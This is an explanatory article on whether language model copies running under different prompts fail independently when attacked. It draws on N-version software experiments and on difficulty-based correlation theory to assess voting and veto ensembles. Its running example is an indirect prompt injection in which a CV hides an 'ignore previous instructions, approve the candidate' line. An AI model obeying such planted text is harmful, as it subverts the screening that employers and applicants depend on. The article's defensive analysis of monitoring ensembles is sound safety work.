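# Do language model samples with different prompts fail independently under attack?

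## What prompt diversification is and what independence would give

Prompt diversification means running one language model several times on the same input, with different instructions each time, and combining the answers. A model can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, and a small change of wording can also change the result. As with juries and second medical opinions, the operator hopes that the other runs will outweigh one run's mistake. How well this works depends on how often the runs make the same mistake on the same input. This becomes a security question when an attacker writes the input and tries to make the runs fail together.

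Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to process job applications. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes an attack in which an applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model treats the line as an order. To guard against this, the company has five copies of one language model read each document first, and each copy answers "safe" or "unsafe".

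Each copy also has its own system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places before the input. Three of the prompts give the model a role, called a persona (security auditor, lawyer or suspicious clerk). Of the other two, one contains a checklist and the other asks for a list of every sentence that reads like a command. All five copies share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves, so only the text before the document differs. One answer from one copy is a sample, and the five samples together form an ensemble.

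Samples can differ even under identical prompts. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero the software always picks the most likely token, and higher values give unlikely tokens more of a chance. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) relied on this randomness alone for variety. They drew 40 samples per question from one model with the same prompt, at temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7, and kept the most frequent final answer, a method they described as a "self-ensemble". On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%.

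Changing the prompt adds a second source of variety. Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, lists rewording the prompt ("prompt ensembling") among the common ways to improve reliability, along with plain repetition with a vote and multi-agent debate, where an operator runs several instances and aggregates their conclusions. For a mathematics competition, Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, had one model attempt each problem eight times, spread over four system prompts, with a vote at the end. The prompts told the model to work step by step, try small cases first, work backwards from the constraints, or name the type of problem before solving it. Some systems also vary the prompt without calling it diversification. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, point out that a "reviewer" agent that checks a "writer" agent is very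 often the same model with a different prompt.

### How the answers combine

An aggregation rule turns the five answers into one decision. When two or more copies fail on the same input (a coincident failure), the rule determines whether that decision is wrong. Under a majority vote, the company's check fails only when at least three of the five copies call an unsafe document safe.

Under a veto, a single objection blocks the document, so an unsafe document gets through only if all five copies miss it. This is far safer against missed attacks, but it hurts honest applicants, because any one copy's false alarm blocks a harmless CV.

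Selecting the best output suits tasks that need more than a yes or no. Each copy might write a summary of the CV, and a selector (a program, a person or another model) then picks one of the five. This works only if at least one summary is good and the selector recognises it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, states that if all members are wrong together on a fraction β of inputs, no rule that outputs one of their answers, whether by voting or selection, can be right on more than 1 − β of inputs.

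Real selectors fall short of the limit. Nitarach's best voted run solved 42 of 50 problems, while the competition's hosts found that 20 attempts by the same model included a right answer for about 45.5 of them on average. Nitarach attributes the gap to "selection loss", in which the right answer is in the pool but a more common wrong answer outvotes it. Some of the gap must come from the hosts using 20 attempts where Nitarach used eight, but selection loss does happen, and voting can't prevent it.

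All of this assumes that the copies only give opinions. If each copy can also open links, search the applicant database or send email while it examines the document, one deceived copy can do the harm by itself, and the other four cannot undo it by objecting afterwards. David C says a successful injection could do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the model's tools. When the copies can act, each extra copy is another target, so the ensemble is more exposed than a single model.

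### What independence would give

Copies of a model fail independently if the chance that they all fail together equals the product of their separate failure rates. If two copies each miss 10% of unsafe documents, and their failures are independent, they will both miss the same document 1% of the time.

The classical result on majorities of independent voters is the Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* states it for a majority vote between two options. If each voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and the voters err independently, then a larger (odd) jury is more often right, and its accuracy approaches certainty as it grows.

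If copies erred independently, a majority vote among only a few of them would be wrong much less often than a single copy. For example, five copies might each err 10% of the time. The majority is wrong when at least three of them err. There are ten ways to pick exactly three erring copies, each with probability 0.1³ × 0.9², which gives 0.81%. Four errors add 0.045% and five add 0.001%, so the majority would err about 0.86% of the time, less than a tenth as often as any single copy. With seven copies, the rate would fall to about 0.27%.

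The jury theorem requires each voter to be right more than half the time, as well as independent. If voters are right less than half the time, adding more makes the majority less accurate. Suppose an attacker finds a style of document that deceives each copy 60% of the time. Even with fully independent failures, a majority of five copies would be wrong 68% of the time, compared with 60% for a single copy. If any one copy could veto a document, only about 8% of such documents would get through, because all five copies would have to miss them.

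Repeated draws from one model can be independent on each document and still fail together across documents. On a single document, each draw uses fresh randomness, and Nowak models the draws as independent, noting correlated calls as an extension. Reliability, though, concerns failures across many documents. If a model always misses one document in ten and always catches the other nine, its repeated runs all miss the same documents, so five votes are no more reliable than one.

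### What correlation takes away

The usual measure of the overlap is the failure correlation, written ρ or φ (phi). An analyst runs two members over the same set of inputs, scores each result 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and computes the ordinary correlation between the two columns. A value of 0 means the failures overlap no more than chance would have it, and 1 means they coincide exactly. Correlation is covariance divided by the two standard deviations. For columns of zeros and ones, the covariance is P(both fail) − p₁p₂, and each standard deviation is √(p(1−p)). Rearranging gives an exact identity for two members:

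P(both fail) = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

With p₁ = p₂ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.4, the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.036. The two copies therefore fail together on 4.6% of inputs, compared with 1% if they were independent. This seemingly moderate correlation makes joint failure more than four times as likely. The multiplier grows as the copies fail less often, because p₁p₂ shrinks faster than the second term.

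The same overlap can also help. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, gives an example with two components that each fail 5% of the time, using a correlation of 0.298 measured between two stages of an intrusion-detection system. Compared with independent failures, this correlation raises the chance that both fail from 0.25% to 1.67%, a factor of 6.7, but lowers the chance that at least one fails from 9.75% to 8.33%, because more of the failures fall on the same inputs. Correlation therefore hurts a veto, which fails only when every member does, and slightly helps a system in which one deceived member is enough to cause harm.

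For groups of more than two members, we need a model of how the whole group fails as well as the pairwise correlation. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a simple model in which all members are right or wrong together with probability ρ, and otherwise err independently. The figures below apply it to five copies that each fail 10% of the time.

| What has to happen | Independent failures | Shared-mode model, ρ = 0.4 |
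|---|---|---|
| One particular copy fails | 10% | 10% |
| At least three of five fail (majority vote) | 0.86% | 4.5% |
| All five fail (veto) | 0.001% | 4.0% |
| At least one of five fails (any deceived copy does harm) | 41% | 29% |

Correlation weakens the veto most. If failures were independent, the veto would miss one document in 100,000, but with correlated failures it misses one in 25. Voting still beats a single copy, but it has lost most of its advantage. In this model, adding copies cannot push the error below 4%, because all the copies fail together that often.

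A common summary of this loss is the number of effective votes, the number of independent voters that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. It follows from the variance of the vote share, which *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives for k members of equal accuracy as p(1−p)(1+(k−1)ρ)/k. With independent voters the variance would be p(1−p)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n yields

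effective votes = k / (1 + (k−1)ρ)

Five voters at ρ = 0.4 are worth 5/2.6, or about 1.9, independent votes. A hundred are worth about 2.5, and adding more would barely help because the formula's upper limit is 1/ρ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which takes this measure from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, found a mean correlation of 0.39 in a panel of nine different models, making the panel worth about 2.2 votes.

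Effective votes are a convenient measure, but the correlation they are calculated from depends on how often the members fail. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that such measures can even reverse the order of two conditions when the agents being compared fail at different rates. If one copy misses 5% of documents and another misses 20%, φ cannot exceed about 0.46, even if the second copy misses every document that the first one misses. A low φ between members with different failure rates is therefore weak evidence that they have separate blind spots.

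The other weakness of ρ is that it describes only pairs. Chen proves that pools with identical failure rates and identical pairwise correlations can differ in how often every member is wrong. With the all-or-nothing shared mode, the majority of the five copies is wrong on 4.5% of documents and all five fail together on 4.0%. If documents instead vary smoothly in difficulty (a beta distribution, with the same 10% failure rate and the same ρ of 0.4), those figures become 7.5% and 1.5%. An operator choosing between a vote and a veto needs to know which pattern holds, and ρ cannot distinguish them, so a direct count of coincident failures is better evidence wherever an experiment supplies one.

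### Inputs that somebody wrote to cause failure

An adversarial input is text that somebody wrote to defeat the model, unlike an ordinary input that happens to be hard. Two kinds matter here, jailbreaks and prompt injections. In its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack by the model's own user that aims to get around restrictions on its output, for instance by overcoming its refusals. Prompt injection exploits the way an application joins untrusted text to its own trusted instructions in a single prompt. The injection is indirect when the attacker plants the text in something the model will later read, as with the doctored CV.

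Either kind is usually scored by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the failure the attacker wants. This rate depends heavily on the attacker. A fixed list of old attack texts is a weaker test than an adaptive attack, which the attacker adjusts to the particular defence. An attack transfers if it was made against one prompt or model and also works on another. Transfer is the central problem for the company's five copies, because a document that deceives the auditor persona and two of the others wins the vote.

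*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that if the models in an ensemble are diverse enough, their failures on a given adversarial input might be treated as largely independent, so the chance of deceiving a majority would fall exponentially as models are added. The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends entirely on the models being diverse enough. NIST is more cautious about the closest practical equivalent, in which "distinctly prompted" or separately fine-tuned models act as detectors monitoring a main model. It warns that the detectors' failures may correlate with those of the main model.

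Independence on ordinary documents would not be enough either. If the five copies failed independently on 10% of wordings, roughly one wording in 117 would still fool the majority, and an attacker who could keep submitting variations would eventually find one. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a condition that would extend Condorcet's guarantee to inputs that someone may alter within set limits. Each member must have a better than even chance of being right on *every* permitted alteration of an input, and those events must be independent across members. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because even if each member can be fooled by some alteration, the attacker still needs a single text that fools a majority. But it is much more demanding than 90% accuracy on ordinary documents, which a copy could achieve even if nearly every document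 had some rewording that would fool it.

Two questions therefore need separate answers. The first is whether different prompts make a model fail on different inputs at all, even when the inputs are ordinary. The same concern arose earlier with conventional software. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported that programs written separately by different people failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The second question is whether any separation between the prompts' failures survives an adversary who searches for inputs on which they fail together.

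## The Knight and Leveson experiment and the record of diverse software

Engineers used redundancy in hardware long before anyone tried it in software. Three copies of a circuit wear out at different times, so a device that takes the majority of their outputs keeps working after one breaks. Running identical copies of a program doesn't protect against bugs in the same way, because every copy has the same bugs and fails on the same inputs. N-version programming was meant to avoid this problem by having several programmers or teams work separately, each writing a complete program to the same specification. The programs then run on the same inputs, and a voter takes the majority result.

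If three programs each fail independently on one input in a thousand, a majority vote among them fails on about three inputs in a million. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), list what advocates hoped to gain from this. Individual programs could be less reliable, since the vote would compensate. Testing would be cheaper, because testers could run two versions on huge numbers of inputs and take agreement as a sign that both were right. One suggestion was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists. By then, two different programs already controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs diverged. Swedish State Railways used a pair of programs that turned the signals red on any disagreement.

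All of this depended on separately written programs seldom failing on the same input. Earlier experiments had found shared faults, but none had a design that could test independence. Knight and Leveson doubted the assumption because people working separately on a hard problem still tend to make the same mistakes.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The task came from an aerospace company and concerned a simple anti-missile system. Each program reads up to 100 points representing radar echoes and checks fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the results, using rules given in the input, to decide whether to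 launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification before handing it out because an earlier study had exposed ambiguities in it.

The students knew the purpose of the experiment and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each finished program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, because a common set would have filtered out faults that several programs shared. Between May and September 1984, fifteen computers ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th "gold" program, which had already undergone several million tests. Each run produced 241 true-or-false results, and a single discrepancy counted as a failure.

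Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and the worst failed on 9,656, just under 1%.

The null hypothesis was that the programs failed independently, each at its own constant rate. If p₁ to p₂₇ are those rates, the chance that no program fails on a given input is

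P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

and the chance that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

The chance that two or more fail together is whatever remains, P_more = 1 − P₀ − P₁. Over n inputs, the number of coincident failures K should then follow a binomial distribution, and for large n the statistic

z = (K − n·P_more) / √(n·P_more·(1 − P_more))

should behave like a draw from the standard normal distribution. A value above 2.33 would reject independence at the 99% level. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 inputs on which at least two programs failed, and z came to 100.51. Independence would have produced about 126 such inputs, a tenth of the number observed.

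The excess is much larger for bigger groups. The last column below comes from multiplying out the 27 published failure rates.

| Programs failing on the same input | Inputs observed | Inputs expected under independence |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly two | 551 | about 126 |
| Exactly three | 343 | about 0.5 |
| Four or more | 361 | less than 0.01 |

On each of two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed. A designer who had measured only how often pairs failed together, and assumed independence beyond pairs, would have badly underestimated how often larger groups failed together.

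Programmers with different teachers and classmates could still write programs that failed on the same inputs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times. Version 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times, including on all 323 inputs where version 8 failed. If the two had failed independently, the expected overlap would have been about 0.3 inputs. Their failure correlation φ is only 0.59, but that is the highest value possible for two failure rates this far apart. The dependence came from the programs' faults and was concentrated in particular pairs. Other pairs hardly overlapped, and version 24 failed 260 times but never on the same input as any Virginia program.

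### Why the programs failed together

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and by their preliminary count about half of them involved two or more programs. One shared fault was a mistake in basic geometry. A program can check whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is either zero or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The omission caused 231 failures in one program and only 37 in another, because the surrounding code differed, but the first program failed whenever the second did.

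Programs with the same mistake could fail on different inputs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles themselves, which is not true when numerical precision is limited. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the failures back to the code. Some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, which suggests that some parts of the problem were harder than others. Other programs failed on the same inputs even though their errors seemed unrelated, because certain special cases caused trouble at several different points in a solution. This second finding is more troubling for anyone who hopes to get independence by making the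 programs look different. The paper concluded that small changes to the development environment would do little to prevent such faults. Eckhardt and Lee had already shown mathematically that failures are dependent when some inputs are harder than others. Littlewood and Miller later showed that programs developed by different methods could in principle fail together less often than they would by chance.

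Programs can also fail together more often than independence predicts without difficult inputs or shared mistakes, through what Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, calls error masking. Suppose a program's output is true if any one of several conditions is true, and the program evaluates one condition wrongly. The error is visible only when all the other conditions are false. Say that happens on a tenth of inputs, and that two programs each get a condition wrong on 1% of inputs, independently of each other. Each program then visibly fails on 0.1% of inputs, so independence predicts a joint failure once in a million inputs. But both errors become visible on the same tenth of inputs, so the true rate is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or once in 100,000, which is ten times the prediction.

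The missile task uses a lot of either-or logic of this kind. Bishop estimates that masking could raise its coincident failures by a factor of ten or a hundred, and suggests that the task may be close to a worst case. That is a good reason not to assume the tenfold excess applies to other problems, but it doesn't justify assuming independence, since most programs mask errors to some extent.

### The dispute over method

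The experiment drew years of criticism from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quote them at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). Avizienis mainly argued that N-version programming is a rigorous process, with rules for isolating teams and documenting their communication, and that Knight and Leveson had tested only their own "casual programming process". He conjectured that a proper process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted.

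His evidence was a later UCLA study in which paid two-person teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of them was identical. Later testing and inspection found 11 more, again with one identical pair.

Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults were the wrong thing to count. A voter compares outputs, so the relevant measure is how often programs fail together, which they can do even when their faults differ. The UCLA team had published no failure rates and had not tested independence, so its results could not contradict Knight and Leveson's. The reply is decisive on the narrow question, because a count of identical faults cannot establish that programs fail independently, as the launch-interceptor programs showed.

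They also argued that the UCLA process limited diversity. Its 64-page specification prescribed algorithms, variables and data structures, and the recovery scheme required all versions to hold identical internal states. Knight and Leveson judged the resulting designs identical for practical purposes. Their own specification was short because they had removed everything about how to solve the problem. They identified a conflict between diversity and comparing programs at intermediate points, because such comparisons force the programs to compute the same intermediate values.

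The complaints about quality and testing were weaker. Joseph called 200 acceptance tests too few, but the students had tested their programs beforehand, and the average failure rate of 0.07% was far lower than the 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment. Knight and Leveson conceded that the UCLA inputs may have been unusually hard. Joseph also objected that a voted system is wrong only when the erroneous outputs agree. But if they disagree, the system has no majority and delivers no output, which is also a failure for a flight computer. The objection that the programmers were students was sound, but it applied equally to the UCLA work.

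Part of Avizienis's case holds up. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, an analysis of 61 distinct faults found in system tests of twenty programs, reports that some faults were shared by as many as 14 components, but most shared faults were trivial and ordinary testing would have caught them. More formal specifications and stricter unit tests could probably have prevented nearly all of them. Bishop describes a later experiment by Lyu and He that used a refined version of the UCLA process. After two acceptance tests, its programs had about 0.05 faults per thousand lines of code, compared with about 3 for the Knight and Leveson programs. After the first acceptance test, an average group of three programs failed about 13 times less often than a single program, or 58 times less often if the voting system's error correction is included.

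Careful development therefore leaves fewer shared faults that can make a vote fail. Nobody on the UCLA side showed that the remaining failures are independent, and the next large experiment was evidence against independence.

### Twenty programs for NASA

In 1985 NASA's Langley Research Center sponsored a study in which sixty programmers from four universities developed and certified twenty programs, as Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) report in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Each program had to estimate a vehicle's acceleration from eight sensors, mounted in pairs on four triangular faces, while detecting and ignoring any that had failed. The programs went through 75 acceptance tests and 1,196 certification tests, then ran on more than 900,000 inputs that simulated their use. According to Knight and Leveson, the team,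 which included Kelly, used a method close to the UCLA one and reached the same conclusion about independence as they had.

Walker and Caglayan (1991), in *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, describe the programmers' mistakes. To find a bad sensor, a program compares all six pairs of faces and looks for the face that the failed comparisons have in common. In three programs, the programmers wrongly assumed that three failed comparisons would always share a face. Five programs, from three of the universities, mishandled the case of four failed comparisons.

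The code behind those five failures varied a good deal. One program reported that the whole system had failed. Another treated four failures the same as five or six. A third counted every failed comparison twice, so that four became eight, a total the program did not handle. A fourth based its answer on the first failed comparison it found, and was wrong in only three of the fifteen possible combinations. The reasoning differed, but several teams had failed to anticipate the same situation. Walker and Caglayan also found coincident failures from conceptually unrelated errors, which agrees with the analysis of the missile programs. Error masking cannot fully explain the dependence, because this task offers little scope for it.

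Published estimates of the improvement from voting differ. Knight and Leveson give an average failure rate of 0.6% for a single NASA program and 0.02% for a group of three, a thirtyfold improvement. Bishop reports a statistically unbiased estimate of only fourfold. He adds that the groups varied widely. Depending on the operating mode, 60% to 80% of the possible groups masked every failure, while a tenth cut the failure rate by 20% or less. An operator uses only one group and cannot tell beforehand how much it will reduce failures.

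The NASA task was repeated in 2002 with a better specification, when 34 teams of four undergraduates at the Chinese University of Hong Kong wrote programs for it. Cai, Lyu and Vouk ran the programs through 100,000 random tests and reported the results in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (2005). Only four programs failed. Two pairs failed together, one on 25 inputs and the other on 32. The researchers take these low numbers as support for N-version programming.

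Given their failure rates, if the programs failed independently, the first pair would have failed together about 8 times, the second about 37 times and the third about 17 times. The observed counts were 25, 32 and 0. The observed total of 57 is close to the expected total of about 62, although individual pairs depart from independence in both directions. With only four faulty programs this is weak evidence, but it is the most favourable result for independence in the record. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N version programming* (2026) reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the original missile task with programs written by language models.

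### One good program or three correlated ones

Voting may still be worthwhile even if programs don't fail independently. Knight and Leveson didn't call it useless, but said it might be less reliable than the theory predicted. In 1997, the software engineer Les Hatton argued that voting among programs whose failures are correlated can still be more reliable than using one good program.

The missile data lend some support to his argument. In their reply, Knight and Leveson reported that groups of three programs averaged 40 failures per million inputs, compared with 700 for a single program, so the vote failed about 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, an average group would have failed on about 1 input in a million, more than 600 times less often than a single program. Correlation removed most of the theoretical benefit, but the remaining benefit was still larger than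 many changes to a development process can offer.

The comparison favors the ensemble in one respect, since three programs cost more than one. A fair comparison would use a single program developed with the whole budget, including extra testing and review. Six of the 27 missile programs never failed in a million runs, so a single program could match or beat an average group of three. But the 200 acceptance tests could not distinguish those six from the rest. A program that fails on 1% of inputs still has about one chance in seven of passing 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson pointed out that almost none of the university experiments had compared N-version programming with other uses of the same money.

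Bishop adds a calculation in which voting helps only if each program is more likely than not to be free of faults. He assumes, pessimistically, that all faulty programs contain the same faults, so a group of three is safe only if at least two members have none. If p is the chance that a program has no faults, the group is safe with probability p²(3 − 2p). At p = 0.5 the group is exactly as risky as one program. At 0.9 it carries roughly a third of the risk, and at 0.99 about a thirtieth. Diversity therefore reduces risk by the largest factor when the programs are already good, which counts against the early hope that voting would make up for cheap ones.

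### What testing cannot establish

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, showed why engineers cannot treat a particular set of programs as independent just because testing found no coincident failures, if lives depend on the system. Such systems often have to meet a failure probability of around one in a billion for a mission of up to ten hours. For a ten-hour mission, that means a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Waiting to see a single failure would take more than a million years on one test system, and 114 years on 10,000 of them.

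Independence seems to avoid the problem. Suppose three programs run once a second and each fails once in a million executions, a rate that engineers can measure. If their failures are independent, the probability that two or more fail together is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per execution, or roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the failures are not independent, the hourly figure could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻². Assuming independence can therefore lower the estimate by up to six orders of magnitude.

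To justify assuming independence, an experimenter would have to measure coincident failures directly, and those are the rare events that made testing impossible. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that each fail about once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would rate the system more than 300 times safer than it is.

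Experiments can refute independence when programs fail often enough for joint failures to appear, as Knight and Leveson's did, but they can never confirm it for very reliable systems. This limit comes from sample size rather than from how programmers think, so it applies to any ensemble whose operator wants to claim a very low rate of joint failure.

### Inputs that nobody chose

The record supports voting as a way to reduce failures, by factors that ran from about four to a few dozen for an average group of three. It does not support multiplying the programs' failure rates together to predict how often they fail at once. Both findings rest on randomly generated inputs. The generator for the missile task followed what people at Boeing considered a realistic pattern of use, and it did not favor inputs that defeated the programs. In a real attack, the other side would have some control over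 what the radar sees.

An opponent who can keep trying will eventually get past the vote, as with the five copies that screen CVs. For an average group of three missile programs, blind guessing would take about 25,000 tries, and the opponent could then reuse the input that worked.

Someone searching for failures can also use one to find others. In *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, Paul Ammann and Knight (1987) varied two coordinates, held the rest fixed, and mapped some of the inputs on which the missile programs failed. At the resolution they used, the failing inputs formed regions with no correct answers inside. The regions differed enormously in size. One showed up on a grid with a spacing of 0.2, while another required a spacing of 0.000001. Once someone has found a point in a large region, its neighbours will fail as well.

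Ammann and Knight proposed exploiting this geometry by running copies of one program on slightly altered versions of the same input, for instance by moving each radar point a tiny distance, so that some versions might fall outside the failure region. This "data diversity" resembles running one language model under several prompts more closely than N-version programming does, because every copy shares the same faults and only the input differs. In their trials, larger shifts escaped the failure region more often, and the chance of escape varied widely between faults. The trials started from failures found by random testing, but an attacker could choose an input deep inside a large failure region, where every copy would still fail after a small shift.

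## Why separately made versions fail together, and what an adversary changes

The 27 programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment worked separately, but their programs still failed on the same inputs. A year before that result appeared, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had given a mathematical reason to expect it in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. If some inputs are harder than others, programs fail together more often than they would by chance, even when the programmers have no contact and no textbook in common.

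### Inputs that are harder than others

Eckhardt and Lee imagine all the programmers who might have taken the job. For each input x, the difficulty function θ(x) is the fraction of them who would write a program that fails on x. An input that every program would handle correctly has θ = 0, and one that half of the programs would fail on has θ = 0.5.

Commissioning two versions separately is like drawing two programs independently at random from this population. On a given input x, each program fails with probability θ(x), independently of the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)².

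A failure rate, however, is an average over all the inputs that arrive in use. One version fails with probability E[θ], the mean difficulty, and a pair fails together with probability E[θ²]. The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, so

P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the rate expected if failures are independent. The second can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input that arises is equally difficult.

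Suppose θ, the chance that a version fails on a given input, is 0.01 on 90% of inputs and 0.5 on the other 10%, the hard ones. A single version then fails 5.9% of the time. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together 0.059², or 0.35%, of the time. The true rate is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5², or 2.5%, about seven times higher. This is because the first version's failure raises the chance that the input is hard from 10% to 85%, which raises the second version's chance of failing from 5.9% to about 43%. The failure correlation φ is 0.39, although neither version influences the other.

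Only variation in difficulty makes the failures dependent. Eckhardt and Lee describe two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally likely, both coins land tails together 26% of the time, compared with 25% if they were independent. Versions can therefore fail half the time and be almost independent, or rarely fail and still be strongly dependent.

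The same function determines what a vote can achieve. By the jury theorem, adding versions to a majority vote makes it more reliable on inputs with θ below 0.5 and less reliable on inputs with θ above 0.5. As the number of versions grows, the majority's failure rate tends towards the share of inputs with θ above 0.5, plus half the share with θ exactly 0.5. In the example above, a majority vote of five versions fails on 5.0% of inputs, only slightly better than the 5.9% for one version, and adding more versions does not improve it. A veto fails only when every version fails. Five versions all miss a hard input 1 time in 32, so a veto among five fails on about 0.3% of inputs, and a veto among ten fails on about 0.01%.

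Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ for real software, so they used invented values. In one example, nearly 99% of inputs caused no failures in any program, and the hardest inputs caused a tenth of the programs to fail. A majority vote of five versions then failed about 100 times less often than a single version. If failures had been independent, it would have failed more than 100,000 times less often. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion took seventeen versions, instead of the five needed if failures were independent. In another example, the vote was most reliable with seven versions and got worse as more were added. Eckhardt and Lee also proved that if θ never exceeds one half on any input, a majority vote is on average at least as good as a single version.

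### Samples drawn under one prompt

This theory fits language models better than it fits the programs it was made for. A finished program either fails on an input or doesn't, but a model that draws its tokens at random fails with some probability. Salako and Strigini (2013) note in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* that the mathematics allows for this. For a language model, θ(x) can be the chance that one sample under a given prompt fails on x. Separate samples are independent once the input is fixed, whereas independence among programmers was an idealisation. Any correlation between samples therefore comes from some inputs being harder than others.

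Difficulty is also much easier to measure for language models than for separately written programs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, doubted that anyone could estimate θ for a particular input, because that would take many separately written programs. The operator of a language model can run one prompt on one document a few hundred times and count the failures. Even a few runs help. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) draws five samples per question from each model and compares all 25 pairings between two models, which keeps information that would be lost by comparing only each model's most common answer.

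At temperature zero, θ is either 0 or 1 on every input, apart from small numerical differences between runs, so its variance is the largest possible for a given failure rate. A higher temperature can move θ away from these extremes. If the model then misses a document 80% of the time instead of always, five runs, any one of which can reject the document, will catch it about two times in three.

Samples no longer fail independently on a fixed input if something random affects several of them at once. Salako and Strigini studied this for programming teams that receive the same specification change or run the same tests. The shared influence adds a covariance term on each input, so the joint failure rate is no longer the product of the two difficulties. With language models, this happens if the operator draws one prompt at random and uses it for every copy, or lets each copy read the previous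 copy's answer.

For example, suppose a large pool of prompts contains one half that a document always fools and another half that it never fools. Two copies both miss the document 25% of the time if their prompts are drawn separately, and 50% of the time if they share one drawn prompt. If the pool contains only two prompts and the operator uses each once, the copies never both miss it. Salako and Strigini discuss a similar rule for programmers, in which a manager lets two teams choose their own algorithms but forbids them to choose the same one.

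### Two prompts with different weak points

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped the assumption that both versions come from the same population. Two teams might use different languages or testing methods, and then each method has its own difficulty function, θA and θB. On a given input x, one version from each method fails with probability θA(x)·θB(x). Averaging this product over inputs and applying the definition of covariance gives

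P(both fail) = E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

If the two methods are the same, the covariance equals the variance, which gives Eckhardt and Lee's formula. If they differ, the covariance is positive when the same inputs are hard for both, and negative when inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In the best case, every input has zero difficulty for at least one method, so the pair never fails together, however often each version fails alone.

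An operator who diversifies prompts relies on this covariance. Suppose two prompts screen documents. Prompt A fails half the time on one 5% slice of the documents and 1% of the time elsewhere. Prompt B does the same with a separate 5% slice. Each fails on 3.45% of documents overall, so if their failures were independent, they would both fail on 0.119%. They actually both fail on 0.059%, about half as many, because each prompt is strong where the other is weak. Two copies of prompt A would both fail on 1.26% of documents, about twenty times as often as the mixed pair.

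Because (θA − θB)² cannot be negative, one copy each of prompts A and B will both fail no more often than the average for two copies of A and two copies of B. The mixed pair can still do worse than two copies of the better prompt. Suppose prompt A fails half the time on 2% of documents and never elsewhere, and prompt B gives the model a persona that makes it miss the same documents 90% of the time. Two copies of A both fail on 0.5% of documents, while one of each both fail on 0.9%. Littlewood and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which two individually inferior methods make the best pair because their weak points differ more.

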